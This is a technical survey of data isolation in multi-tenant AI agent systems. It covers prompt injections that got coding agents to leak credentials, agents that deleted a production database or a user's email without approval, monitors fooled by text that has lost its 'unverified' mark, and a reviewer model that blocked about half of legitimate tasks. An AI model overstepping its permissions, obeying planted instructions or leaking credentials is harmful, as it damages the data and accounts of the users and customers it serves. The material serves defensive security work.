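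A related fault exposed ChatGPT users' data in 2023, according to tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026). A cancelled request left its reply in a pooled connection, and the next request to use that connection received it. Names, billing addresses and the last four digits of card numbers reached the wrong users over nine hours. The fault was in a software library, not the model.

Baig and colleagues avoid the problem by opening a new connection for every request. They measured the added delay at 638 milliseconds, with 512 spent connecting and logging in and 126 setting up the session, though they had earlier called it negligible. A typical query took 30 milliseconds. They ran the test over a virtual private network, so the delay would be shorter for a service located beside its database.

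The team now thinks a pool that resets the scope whenever it lends a connection would be the better design. They haven't built one, because a faulty reset would cause the leak they want to prevent. An operator could make such a fault less dangerous by also clearing the scope when a connection comes back, since a session with no scope got no rows in the team's local test.

### Relevant passages that the user may not read

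Agents often search documents by meaning. Embedding models give passages with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, and a vector index finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the user's question. The numbers don't show who may read a passage. If a bank developer asks why a form rejects valid card numbers, and the retailer once fixed the same fault, the retailer's notes may be the best match in the index, and improving the search makes it more likely to return them.

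Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, state what a safe search has to return. For a question q from user u, it is the set

{ d : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit },

where d is a passage, θ is the minimum relevance and P is the access policy. An ordinary vector search applies only the first condition.

Arceo and Narsing, who work at Red Hat, tested the second condition in OGX, an open-source framework for AI services formerly called Llama Stack. OGX uses attribute-based access control, which compares a user's attributes, such as team or project, with those of the data. The server labels each document when someone uploads it. It checks whether the user may search a store, then checks each passage the search finds, and refuses anything no rule permits. Forbidden passages never reach the model, so all tenants can share one model.

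The test used three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each. In 300 searches, a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's documents.

| Test | Leaks without the check | Leaks with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 300 requests for another tenant's documents | 98% to 100% | 0% |
| 90 prompt injections | 62% to 80% | 0% |

The 98% to 100% figure is weak evidence about accidental leaks, because every query was for forbidden material and the unfiltered search returned it. In a separate benchmark with nearly identical artificial passages from different tenants, 52% of unfiltered queries leaked. The 0% result is more informative, because the check doesn't use the wording of the prompt, so an injection can't change its outcome. The check does depend on correct labels, and Arceo and Narsing assume that each login maps to the right tenant and that nobody changes a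 document's owner after the upload.

The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search: about 14 to confirm the user's login, about 5 to find the right store and less than one to evaluate the policy. The model took three to seven seconds to answer. Running the agent's whole loop of model and tool calls on the server added more time than the check, about three seconds. The check stopped every leak even when the loop didn't run on the server, but only if the user's own software called the filtered search. An altered program could call an unfiltered search if the server still offered one.

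Filtering after the search can also miss relevant passages that the user is allowed to read. If the bank owns one in 100 of the passages that match a question equally well, the search would have to fetch about 500 to find five that the bank may read. Arceo and Narsing's system fetched five times as many passages as it needed and then removed the forbidden ones. It leaked nothing, but the share of relevant, permitted passages it found fell from 100% with 100 passages in the index to 10% with 1,000 and 0.2% with 50,000. To avoid this loss, Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the filter during the search, such as Qdrant, Milvus or PostgreSQL with the pgvector extension.

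### Separate stores, namespaces and shared stores

An operator can also avoid mixing the records by giving each tenant a separate database or index. Another option is to give each tenant a namespace, a named section of a shared store, and confine each search to one namespace.

| Arrangement | Isolation | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate store for each tenant | Strongest, because a search has no other tenant's records to find | Highest, with capacity, backups and upgrades for every store | A weak or reused password, or a connection to the wrong store |
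| A namespace for each tenant | Strong if the server chooses the namespace | One installation, but many sections to manage | A wrong name, or a default section that everyone shares |
| One shared store with a filter | Only as good as the filter and the label on each record | Least hardware, but the most testing | A missing filter, or a record with the wrong owner |

As with a tenant number, the server should take the namespace's name from the user's credential, not from the agent.

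Separate stores don't necessarily give better search results. In Arceo and Narsing's benchmark, a filtered shared index and separate indexes for each tenant both put the right passage first every time. The filtered index returned fewer irrelevant passages, so 43% of its results were relevant, compared with 20% for the separate indexes. This is probably because the filtered index didn't replace the other tenants' passages it removed, whereas the separate indexes filled all five places with whatever the tenant had.

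Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a much stricter separation in *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*. They gave the human resources, finance and research departments of a fictional company separate models as well as separate data stores. No prompt made one department's model reveal another's data, as expected, since no model was connected to another department's data.

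Their infrastructure tests did find leaks. The team counted 55 tests and reported that the design defended against 92% of them.

| Test | Failures | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| 35 attempts to obtain a vector database's credentials | 2 | Attackers got into two tenants' databases through weak or leaked passwords |
| 20 entries in shared logs | 2 | Entries exposed data to a tenant that should not have seen it |

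The 92% is the average of the success rates for the two tests. It can't be used to predict how a real system would fare, because the number of passwords an attacker guesses depends on how strong they are. The location of the failures is more useful than the average. Separate stores kept the departments' searches apart, but the departments still shared a logging system, and each store had a password that an attacker could steal.

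Separate models were also the most expensive part of the design. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the hardware for one large model can cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The coding company could instead give the bank and the retailer separate stores and let them share a model, as long as each request contains only one customer's passages.

### One user's habits in another's answers

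An agent's memory holds notes that it saves in one session and loads in later ones. If a team shares one memory, the agent can reuse what it worked out for one member when it helps another, but it may also pass on things the first member would not have shared. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent saves one scientist's methods. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent's summary reveals the scientist's unpublished research.

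Memory can also spread instructions that were right for only one user. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about hospital records. One user asks it to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition, and when another user asks the same question about the calendar year, the agent gives the wrong number without mentioning the assumption.

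The team wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it, and tested them on later users' tasks that the agent could otherwise complete. They also tried having a language model remove personal preferences and local rules from each interaction before the agent saved it.

| Shared memory | Later runs that changed | Later runs that changed after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in a simulated Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |
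| Hospital database eICU, with saved code | 71% | 33% |
| Hospital database MIMIC-III, with saved code | 60% | 41% |

Cleaning worked well for conversations but much less well for the hospital agent, which also saved the code it had written. The cleaner removed the sentence about the past 12 months but left the line of code that applied it. On the simpler hospital database, nearly all failures were wrong answers that looked normal, but on the more complicated one the agent often produced no answer, which a user would at least notice.

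These rates don't show how common the problem is in practice, because Yang and colleagues chose conventions that would cause errors, matched them with related tasks, and used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Better models may ask more often what a user means, but they would still have trouble recognising a local rule inside working code, especially if nothing records who wrote the code or for what purpose.

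### Saved logins

Shared memory can also carry a user's authority, such as a login. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 763 logins from 99 simulated users into one memory. When an agent searched it for notes on a task, the top five results included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps the task required. The figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes, and only dividing the memory by user brought it to zero.

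In the first tests by So and colleagues, agents rarely used other people's logins stored in memory. One model did so in none of 60 runs with ordinary notes, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. The researchers then removed the user's own login and had the memory present one other person's login as the user's. Seven models each used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and changed the other person's account in as many as 15. Restoring the user's own login alongside the other person's almost eliminated misuse in the two models they tested.

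An ordinary test of whether the agent completed its task can miss that it was using the wrong person's account. In 29 runs, the agent passed the official check while logged in as somebody else. In one of those runs, it bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card.

Adding the owner's name to otherwise identical notes reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 runs. A general instruction to use only the requester's own logins was much less effective, reducing misuse from 31 to 13 of 35 runs for one model and from 31 to 25 for another. But a name in a note is only text, which the model may or may not follow. When So and colleagues labelled another user's login with the requester's name, two models used it in 13 and 19 of 35 runs, and more often in another format. They recommend taking the owner's name from an authenticated session and also dividing the memory by user.

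### Recording who may read a memory

A memory service has to record a note's owner when it saves the note, because the owner may be impossible to work out later. When So and colleagues asked a language model to identify the owners of unlabelled notes from a list of users, it succeeded for 69% of them, and for none where the username was a phone number.

Software that records who owns each piece of data can still lose that information. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system that extracted facts from users' notes and saved each fact separately. The extraction step left the owner blank, and the system treated blank as "shared with everyone", so a note about Alice's private meeting would have produced a fact that any user could read. The developers found the fault before it exposed any outside user, and fixed it with one line of code that copies the owner from the original note.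 In the hotel database, a blank owner hid a row from everyone, which is the safer default.

*Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes a general rule that a write to shared memory may keep or narrow the set of people who can read the information, but must never silently widen it. Under this rule, a summary of one bank developer's session would stay private until an authorized person shared it with the team.

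Every way of reading the memory must also apply the same rule. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service from a company where several of them work. MemClaw lets a customer restrict a memory to one agent or one team. In May 2026 they found that an agent could fetch another team's memory if it knew the memory's identifier, because the fetch function checked only which customer the agent belonged to. The company fixed this the next day, and in a new test all 36 forbidden requests failed.

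The results for searching were less clear. In 72 of 164 searches (44%), the service returned a memory that the searching agent should not have seen, even though the search named the agent's own team as a filter. Another test of the same service found no leaks between teams in 80 searches. Margalit and colleagues report that the boundary between customers held, but they ran their tests from a single customer's account, so the evidence is mainly the check in the code.

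*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models decide what to share, using a benchmark that labels each piece of information with the users who may see it. Even the best models did not reliably keep information to those users. Controls outside the model do better. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), Mudgal and colleagues found in tests with invented users that any one of three measures blocked leaks through a pooled memory: dividing the store, filtering by owner, or checking the owner of each result before the model reads it.

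An operator can also delete session data as soon as the work is done, but deletion can fail. When Zhang and colleagues tested this on a remote server, data remained after 4 of 30 attempts because of network faults, a crash and a locked file. Neither deletion nor an owner filter in the memory service protects notes from an agent whose cloud permissions let it read the underlying storage directly.

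## Secrets that reach beyond one tenant

If the secret an agent uses to access storage gives access to every tenant's data, a single prompt injection can expose all of it. Two research teams found that this can happen on Amazon's agent platform even when each agent has its own clean machine.

### Four properties of a secret

An operator has to decide on four properties of a secret, including its lifetime and location. Engineers sometimes call a secret safe on the basis of just one of these, because it expires soon or because it sits in a vault, a service that stores secrets and releases them to approved callers.

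| Property | A poor choice for the coding company | A better one |
|---|---|---|
| What the secret opens | Every customer's repositories | The bank's payments repository |
| How long it lasts | Until someone revokes it | Until shortly after the job ends |
| Where it sits | In a file or variable on the runner | In a service outside the runner |
| Who can present it | Anyone with a copy | Only the job that received it |

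A good choice for one property of a credential doesn't make up for a poor choice for another. TanStack's stolen credential was short-lived but was held in the runner's memory, and Cline's npm token remained valid after a botched revocation.

Most API keys and tokens work for anyone who has a copy. An operator can sometimes tie a token to a private key that never leaves one machine, so a thief can't use the token anywhere else. This does little against prompt injection, because an agent that follows a planted instruction can use the token on that machine.

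A secret is tenant-scoped if it opens only one tenant's resources, no matter who presents it. A key to all customers' repositories is not tenant-scoped even if the coding company's software adds the word "bank" to each request, because anyone who holds the key can write "retailer" instead.

### Agents that can read their own keys

A conventional web server also keeps passwords in its environment while it handles untrusted text, but an attacker has to find a flaw in the server's code to reach them. If an agent has shell access, an attacker may be able to get its secrets just by asking for them.

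A leak also requires a way to send the secret out, and an agent usually has several. Blocking unknown network destinations closes some of them, but an agent that answers bug reports in public can still put a key in its answer. A filter that searches the answer for known keys will miss a key that the agent has written in a different form.

In April 2026, researchers published attacks of this kind under the name "Comment and Control". They planted instructions in GitHub issues, comments and proposed code changes, which got coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub to disclose credentials from the runners they were working on. Both the instructions and the stolen credentials passed through GitHub, so the attacker needed no server. Ephemeral runners don't prevent this theft because it happens during the job.

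An agent may also find a secret that nobody meant to give it. NHI Mgmt Group's *System prompts are not security controls in AI agent governance* describes an incident at PocketOS in which a coding agent, while trying to fix a problem, found an API token with far too many permissions and used it to delete a production database in nine seconds. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, while a shorter lifetime would have helped only if the token had already expired when the agent found it.

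Removing the secrets from the environment, as Goel did, is more reliable than telling the agent to leave them alone. But the agent still has to call models, databases and code repositories, so another component has to hold the secrets.

### A gateway full of keys

For calls to models, that component is often the gateway. Suppose the coding company has 40 customers and uses two outside model providers. If it opens a separate account for each customer at each provider, its gateway holds 80 keys. If it uses one account per provider, the gateway holds only two keys, but each serves all 40 customers.

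Separate keys limit the damage if one leaks, and let the company cut off one customer's key without stopping the others. They don't help if an attacker takes over the gateway, which can read all 80. Depending on its permissions, a stolen key may let the thief run up charges or reach files and customised models stored in the provider's account. Keeping the keys in the gateway makes its software a valuable target, but removes them from thousands of runners. This is usually a good trade because the gateway, unlike an agent, doesn't follow instructions in the text it passes on.

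LiteLLM is an open-source program that many companies use as a gateway. It offers one interface to more than 100 language models, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM*. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) notes that frameworks for building agents install it automatically, so other developers have it without having chosen it.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that other targets also used. A compromised copy of Trivy had exposed the token that LiteLLM's developers used to publish releases. Coopersmith (2026) made the same connection that day in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, a post to a security mailing list.

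The malicious code searched files and environment variables for secrets and sent them to the attackers. According to OSV, these included private login keys, passwords for databases and code repositories, and Kubernetes tokens. In one version, the code was in LiteLLM's proxy server, which acts as a gateway. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, explains that the other version was worse because installing it was enough to trigger the theft. That version also had a bug that kept starting new processes until the machine crashed, and those crashes exposed the attack, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*.

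PyPI isolated the package within hours. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* puts the exposure at two to three hours, but the times it gives are only 46 minutes apart. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* reports about 97 million downloads a month, or about 135,000 an hour on average. Many of those downloads come from automated jobs, and users who had pinned an older version would not have received the malicious ones. Comparitech also repeats an estimate of 500,000 stolen credentials, which is too uncertain to measure the damage.

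This was a theft by outsiders rather than a leak between tenants, but it matters to tenants because malware on a shared gateway can reach every tenant's keys. Waiting a few days before installing new releases would have avoided these two versions. The coding company could also keep the keys in a vault and have the gateway fetch only the one it needs for each request. But if the gateway's own login opens the whole vault, an attacker who controls the gateway can fetch the other keys too. The vault therefore needs proof of which customer's job is behind each request, in a form the gateway can't forge. A compromised gateway could then obtain only the keys of customers who used it during the attack.

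### Isolated agents with a shared role

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running agents on AWS, Amazon's cloud. According to AWS's *Security and access controls*, every session runs in its own microVM and shares no state or files with other sessions. The customer owns the execution role that sets the session's cloud permissions, but AWS tools can create one automatically.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that AWS's starter toolkit created a role that gave each agent permissions over all resources of certain types in the customer's AWS account, instead of only the agent's own. Unit 42 called the result "Agent God Mode". An attacker who took over one agent could read and alter the memory of the others, download the container images that held their code, and start agents with greater privileges.

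Reading another agent's memory required its identifier, which an outsider wouldn't know. But the role also allowed any agent to download the other agent's image, and Unit 42 found the identifier there, so a hard-to-guess identifier was a poor substitute for a permission check.

The role also let an agent use any code interpreter in the account. An interpreter runs code under its own role, so an agent with few permissions could gain more by running code in an interpreter that had them. A reviewer who read only the agent's role would not have seen these extra permissions.

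Unit 42's findings began with an agent that an attacker had already taken over. The security company Zenity showed how easy such a takeover could be. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how Zenity's researchers built a simple agent with standard tools and asked it, in an ordinary chat, to send them its credentials. The agent retrieved temporary credentials for the execution role from a service inside its microVM that supplies them to programs. It sent them to the researchers, and they also worked on the researchers' own computer.

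With those credentials, the researchers could reach the other AgentCore agents in the same account and region. They could read source code and private conversations, start internal agents, and collect stored keys for outside services. They also planted instructions in other agents' long-term memory. Stolen credentials expire after some hours, but the planted instructions stay until somebody finds them, so the attacker can keep influencing an agent without access to the account.

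The microVMs worked as intended throughout. No code crossed from one machine to another, because the agents' shared permissions made that unnecessary.

| | What the default role opened | What a role for one agent opens |
|---|---|---|
| Container images | Every agent's, and those of unrelated programs | The agent's own |
| Memory and conversations | Every agent's | The agent's own |
| Other agents | All of them | None, or a named few |
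| Code interpreters | All of them, with their own permissions | One named interpreter |
| Stored keys for outside services | Other agents' keys as well | Those that the agent uses |

Everything the two teams reached was in a single AWS customer's account, so the boundary that failed was between teams or agents, not between AWS customers. But if the coding company ran all its customers' agents in one AWS account, the same role would let the retailer's agent reach the bank's data.

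AWS changed the role several months after the first reports. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* gives the date of Unit 42's publication, and the other dates come from Unit 42 and from Cornelißen's summary of Zenity's report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Unit 42 reports the toolkit's roles to AWS |
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports that an agent can obtain its role's credentials |
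| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports how much the default role opens |
| 28 January 2026 | AWS sends Unit 42 clarifications |
| 14 February 2026 | New agents start with a stricter version of the credentials service |
| 25 February 2026 | AWS tells Zenity that it is working on the cause; the role is unchanged |
| 8 April 2026 | Unit 42 publishes its findings |
| 12 April 2026 | AWS closes Zenity's first report as "informative" |
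| 22 June 2026 | Zenity checks again and finds the role unchanged |
| 29 September 2026 | Zenity finds the role much narrower |
| 8 October 2026 | Zenity publishes its findings |

By 29 September the role no longer let an agent start other agents, read private conversations or open AWS's store of secrets. Zenity knows only that AWS made the change after 22 June. The stricter credentials service requires an extra step before it returns credentials, which stops the simplest tools but not code that can send arbitrary requests.

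AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability. A spokesperson told two news outlets that Zenity had shown "expected and documented behavior". The documentation supports part of this reply, because in it AWS warns customers that any code or actor inside the virtual machine can obtain the role's credentials, and advises them to grant only the permissions they need. AWS also told Unit 42 that nobody should use the automatically created roles in production, and it now gives a similar warning about the policies that its command-line tool creates.

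However, AWS added the warning about the toolkit's roles only after Unit 42's report, and a company that has a working agent may never replace its default role. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports that AWS and SANS, a security training organisation, recommend denying whatever no rule allows. AWS's own default role fell far short of this until at least 22 June. A fair description is that the isolation worked and the documentation described the danger, but the default was unsafe. Narrowing the default protects new users, but companies that set up agents earlier should check whether their roles still have the old permissions.

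The role also matters when a flaw is unrelated to it. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 29 September 2026) reports two vulnerabilities in AgentCore's software kit that could let attackers run commands in an agent's sandbox and reach its AWS credentials. How much an attacker gains depends on what those credentials can access.

### Issuing a secret for one tenant

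A role limited to one agent can still give access to several tenants' data. If the coding company uses the same agent for all 40 customers, "the agent's own memory" contains every customer's notes. The permissions have to be limited to the data of the customer whose job is running.

The company first needs a separate key for each customer, stored at a separate path in the vault, and a rule that lets the bank's jobs read only the bank's path. On AWS, the equivalent of this rule is a policy that names the bank's resources. AWS advises customers to use specific identifiers in production, and a wildcard only where they want to allow every resource of that type. Separate paths don't help if they hold copies of the same key, so where an outside service can't issue a key for part of an account, the company has to open an account for each customer.

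A separate AWS account for each customer is a stronger boundary, because a role in one account can't open another account's resources unless somebody grants it access. Such grants need care, and Trend Micro's *Cross-service confused deputy prevention for AgentCore* recommends two conditions that let AgentCore use a role only on behalf of resources in the role's own account. The conditions are free, but they would not have stopped the attacks that Unit 42 and Zenity described, because all the agents in those attacks were in one account.

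The operator should issue the credential when the job starts, based on an identity that the job can't choose. The bank's developer logs in to the web application, which records that the job belongs to the bank. The platform that creates the runner then signs a short statement naming the customer and repository and giving an expiry time. The vault verifies the signature and issues a credential for the bank, so the runner's disk image doesn't need to contain a vault password. Several standards exist for such signed identities.

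A company with hundreds of customers may not want to maintain hundreds of roles. AWS lets a trusted program request temporary credentials for one broad role and attach a narrower policy to the request, so the resulting session has only the permissions that both allow. If the program doesn't attach the policy, the job gets all of the role's permissions. The program should not start a job that has no customer recorded, and only the program should be able to use the broad role.

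The agent could still reach the credential if the operator placed it on the runner. A credential proxy outside the microVM avoids this. The agent sends it a request without a key, and the proxy identifies the job from its connection or signed identity and checks that the job may use that service. The proxy then adds the key and forwards the request. For AWS, the proxy has to sign the request itself, because AWS requires callers to prove they have the secret without sending it.

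A planted instruction can't make the agent reveal a key it has never received, but it can still make the agent send requests through the proxy. The proxy therefore has to check each request's destination as well as its sender, and should add the bank's repository key only to requests for the repository service. If the proxy follows a redirect to another site and sends the key along, it leaks the key. Some services repeat a request's headers in their error messages, so the proxy also has to remove keys from replies before the agent sees them.

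Like a model gateway, the proxy is a risk because it holds many keys in one place. A separate proxy for each customer reduces that risk but adds software to run and update. A shared proxy is cheaper, and it can limit the damage by holding each customer's key only while handling that customer's request. Either kind needs to be simple enough to review closely, and neither should run tenants' code.

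If a role turns out to be too broad, limits on the agent being called give some protection. In December 2025, Kamino found in *I tried Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime after it added support* that AgentCore had gained policies that an operator attaches to an agent to control who may call it. In AWS, an explicit deny overrides any permission, so a policy on the fraud team's agent could refuse calls from the payments team's role even if that role allowed them.

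The credential should stop working when the job ends. Deleting the vault's copy doesn't achieve this, because a stolen copy still works. The operator has to revoke the credential at the service that accepts it, then confirm that the service rejects it. Cline found that a credential's absence from a management page is not enough confirmation.

Some credentials are hard to revoke individually. A service may accept a signed token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. An AWS administrator can revoke a role's temporary credentials by denying all sessions that began before a chosen time, but this also interrupts legitimate jobs using the same role. If 40 customers share a role, revoking one stolen credential interrupts everyone's work, so an administrator may hesitate to do it. Giving each customer a separate role limits the interruption to the customer whose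 credential was stolen.

### How long an unused secret stays valid

An operator can calculate how much validity it hands out and never uses. Suppose the coding company has 100 agents, each of which performs 200 two-minute tasks a day, and issues a 15-minute token for every task. That makes 20,000 tokens a day. Each remains valid for 13 minutes after its task has ended, so the needless validity is

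100 × 200 × (15 − 2) = 260,000 minutes, or about 4,333 hours a day.

The tasks need only 667 hours, so for about 87% of the time that tokens are valid, the company doesn't need them but a thief could still use them. On average, 208 tokens are valid at any moment, and about 181 of them belong to finished tasks.

| Token policy | Needless validity per day |
|---|---|
| 60-minute tokens | 19,333 hours |
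| 15-minute tokens | 4,333 hours |
| 5-minute tokens | 1,000 hours |
| 15-minute tokens, revoked 10 seconds after each task | 56 hours |

The company can't always choose the shortest lifetime. AWS's token service has a fifteen-minute minimum for a role's temporary credentials. Very short-lived tokens also expire during slow tasks, so the software has to renew them, and work stops sooner if the service that issues them goes down. Prompt revocation reduces exposure more than a shorter lifetime does in this example, but it requires a service that can cancel single tokens. A proxy can provide most of the same benefit by refusing a job's requests as soon as the job ends. The token's remaining minutes then matter only if someone breaks into the proxy.

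Total hours can be misleading, however. If each agent instead had one permanent key, 100 keys would be valid for 2,400 hours a day, of which 1,733 would be needless. That is fewer needless hours than with 15-minute tokens, but permanent keys are more dangerous because a stolen key works until somebody notices, while a token stolen during a task works for at most 15 minutes.

The total also doesn't account for how many customers' data each secret opens. The 4,333 hours equal 4,333 customer-hours of exposure if each 15-minute token opens one customer's data, but about 173,000 if each opens all 40 customers' data. Limiting each token to one customer's data reduces exposure by a factor of 40, while cutting the lifetime from 15 minutes to five reduces it by a factor of a little over four. If the coding company can't do both at once, it should limit the tokens' access first.

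Neither figure measures the probability of theft. An automated attacker may need only seconds, and the agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. Giving a secret a short lifetime mainly limits how long a thief can keep using it, and also protects against copies found later in logs or old disk images.

### Misuse of access that an agent properly holds

A tenant-scoped secret keeps the bank's agent out of the retailer's data, but the agent can still do harm within the bank's own data. An agent with permission to change the payments repository can break the payments code or copy it into a public comment. The proxy will add the correct key to the request, and the repository service will accept the request.

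SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a failure that involved no second tenant and no attacker. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete from an inbox and to wait for approval. The agent started deleting them without approval. It seems to have lost the instruction when it compressed a large inbox to fit the model's context. The agent already had access only to Yue's own email, so limiting its access to one person would not have helped. A credential that allowed reading but not deletion would have prevented the deletions.

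SmarterArticles also reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of thousands of test runs. That rate depends on the tasks the researchers chose and doesn't measure how often agents reach another tenant's data, but the study shows that an agent may be able to do much more than its user means to allow. An operator can turn some of the user's intended limits into permissions, for instance by issuing a read-only credential at first and a separate one for changes after the user approves them.

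Software can check such permissions more thoroughly than a person can. EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (December 2026) reported that Amazon's AWS Greenlight checks agents' access controls with automated reasoning, which uses logic to work out what a set of rules allows. This kind of check could show that a payments agent's role also gives it access to the fraud team's files, but it could not show whether a change to the payments code is the one the developer wanted, because the role allows both right and wrong changes.

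## When one model's output becomes another's instruction

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but when several models work together, what an agent tries to do often depends on text another model wrote. The coding company might use a cheap model to summarise a bug report, a stronger one to plan the repair and a third to write the code. Model output injection is the harm that results when another model, a program or a user trusts a model's output as an instruction, code or fact. It doesn't require an attacker, because a wrong summary can do the same damage.

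| Receiver | What it does with the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A program | Executes it | A web page shows one customer's summary to another customer and runs the markup in it as code |
| Another model | Obeys it | A planning model treats a sentence in a summary as an order |
| A person or service | Believes it | A reviewer approves a change because the summary says that all tests passed |

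Programmers prevent SQL injection by keeping data separate from commands, but a language model can't enforce that separation. Stopping a model from believing misleading text is even harder, because the text need not contain an instruction for a filter to remove. *PIPES* (2026) cites work by Schlichtkrull in which misleading data subverted research agents without any embedded command.

### How a sentence loses its origin

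Suppose the coding company has an agent that reads every customer's bug reports each night and adjusts the settings of the shared service. Someone at the retailer uploads a document that falsely states that the coding company's operations team has approved turning off code review for all customers.

| Stage | What happens to the sentence | What the next stage can tell about its origin |
|---|---|---|
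| The retailer's document | It claims that operations gave approval | The retailer supplied it |
| Summarising model | It becomes "operations has approved turning off code review" | Nothing, unless the summary names the document |
| Planning model | It becomes a step in the night's plan | It looks like the company's own decision |
| Settings tool | The tool accepts the agent's valid credential and makes the change | The log names the company's agent |

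The bank lost its code review because of a document it never saw. The boundary between customers failed, and the harm reached the bank through the summary. The summarising model turned a customer's claim into a plain statement, which removed its origin, and neither the planning model nor the tool could recover it.

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured the effect of this loss by giving monitoring models 40 risky actions, each with a note saying that the action was authorised. Removing an "unverified" mark from the note raised the approval rate from 5% to 60% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6% to 98.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some monitors, such as Mistral 7B, approved everything even with the mark.

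Ordinary components lost the "unverified" mark without any attacker. Summarising models dropped it in 10% to 13% of their outputs, and models that shorten notes for memory dropped it in 36% to 90%. In a complete chain of summariser, memory and monitor, approval of risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%, depending on the monitor. The low starting figure makes the monitors look somewhat better than they were, because with the mark in place they also refused about half or more of the safe requests. A better summariser kept the wording about verification in 98% of cases, up from 59%, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. Most of these models were small and open, and Hu wrote the 40 actions by hand, so the rates may be quite different for the models that companies use now.

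Summarising can also defeat a filter further along the chain. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that summarising removes an injection's telltale phrases before the text reaches memory.

### Why a chain can be weaker than its models

Even if each of the company's three models refused every command hidden in a document during testing, the planning model's result is weak evidence of how the chain will behave. In the chain, the command reaches the planner as a claim in another model's summary, through the same channel as its legitimate work.

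Models also differ in how readily they accept other agents' reports. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which gave false reports at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle have worked out which scout was unreliable, but nobody warned it that one might be. When that rate was higher, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

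A second model that checks the first, such as an injection detector, helps less if both make the same mistakes. This may well happen when the checker and the planner are built on the same model, since Anthropic found that agents built on one model behave very much alike. In one run, 18 of 30 agents gave a new code branch exactly the same name. This doesn't directly show that they share security errors, but it is a reason to doubt that such a checker is independent.

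A reviewing model can still be useful. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a chain in which one agent did research, a second reviewed the result and a third carried out the action. When they planted a forged approval in a document, the reviewer never approved an unsafe action, but it became so strict that it also blocked about half of the legitimate tasks.

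The researchers then replaced the reviewer with a compromised program that forged approvals, and every unsafe action went ahead. An independent policy check just before the action stopped all of them, even with the reviewer still compromised. Requiring a signed approval was not enough against an attacker who had the signing key, because a signature shows who issued an approval, not whether the action is allowed. The policy in the main test copied the researchers' own labels of safe and unsafe tasks, so the perfect score shows that the check enforced its rules, not that it could identify unsafe tasks on its own. A separately written list of permitted actions gave the same result.

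### Secrets that travel between agents

Agents also pass on secrets that nobody asked them to reveal. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (October 2026), Ogundoyin and Ikram gave teams of agents 485 tasks from business, finance, health care and law. Each task included a protected fact that only some agents were allowed to access. They then reran the tasks with more agents and different communication patterns, and counted how often the fact reached one of the added agents, none of which were allowed to access it.

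| Communication pattern | Agents | Tasks in which the fact reached an added agent, with no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 2 | 0%, because there were no added agents |
| One coordinator with workers | 7 | 35.3% |
| Everyone talks to everyone | 4 | 45.6% |
| Everyone talks to everyone | 7 | 44.1% |
| Everyone talks to everyone | 10 | 44.7% |
| Two-level hierarchy | 7 | 49.9% |

When an attacker targeted the agents' internal channels, the figure for the hierarchy reached 52.2%. The share of tasks with any unauthorised disclosure stayed between 61% and 63% in every pattern, so adding agents changed who received a leaked fact but hardly affected whether it leaked. When one agent asked another to confirm a particular value, the reply disclosed the protected fact 26% of the time, compared with under 3% for any other kind of turn.

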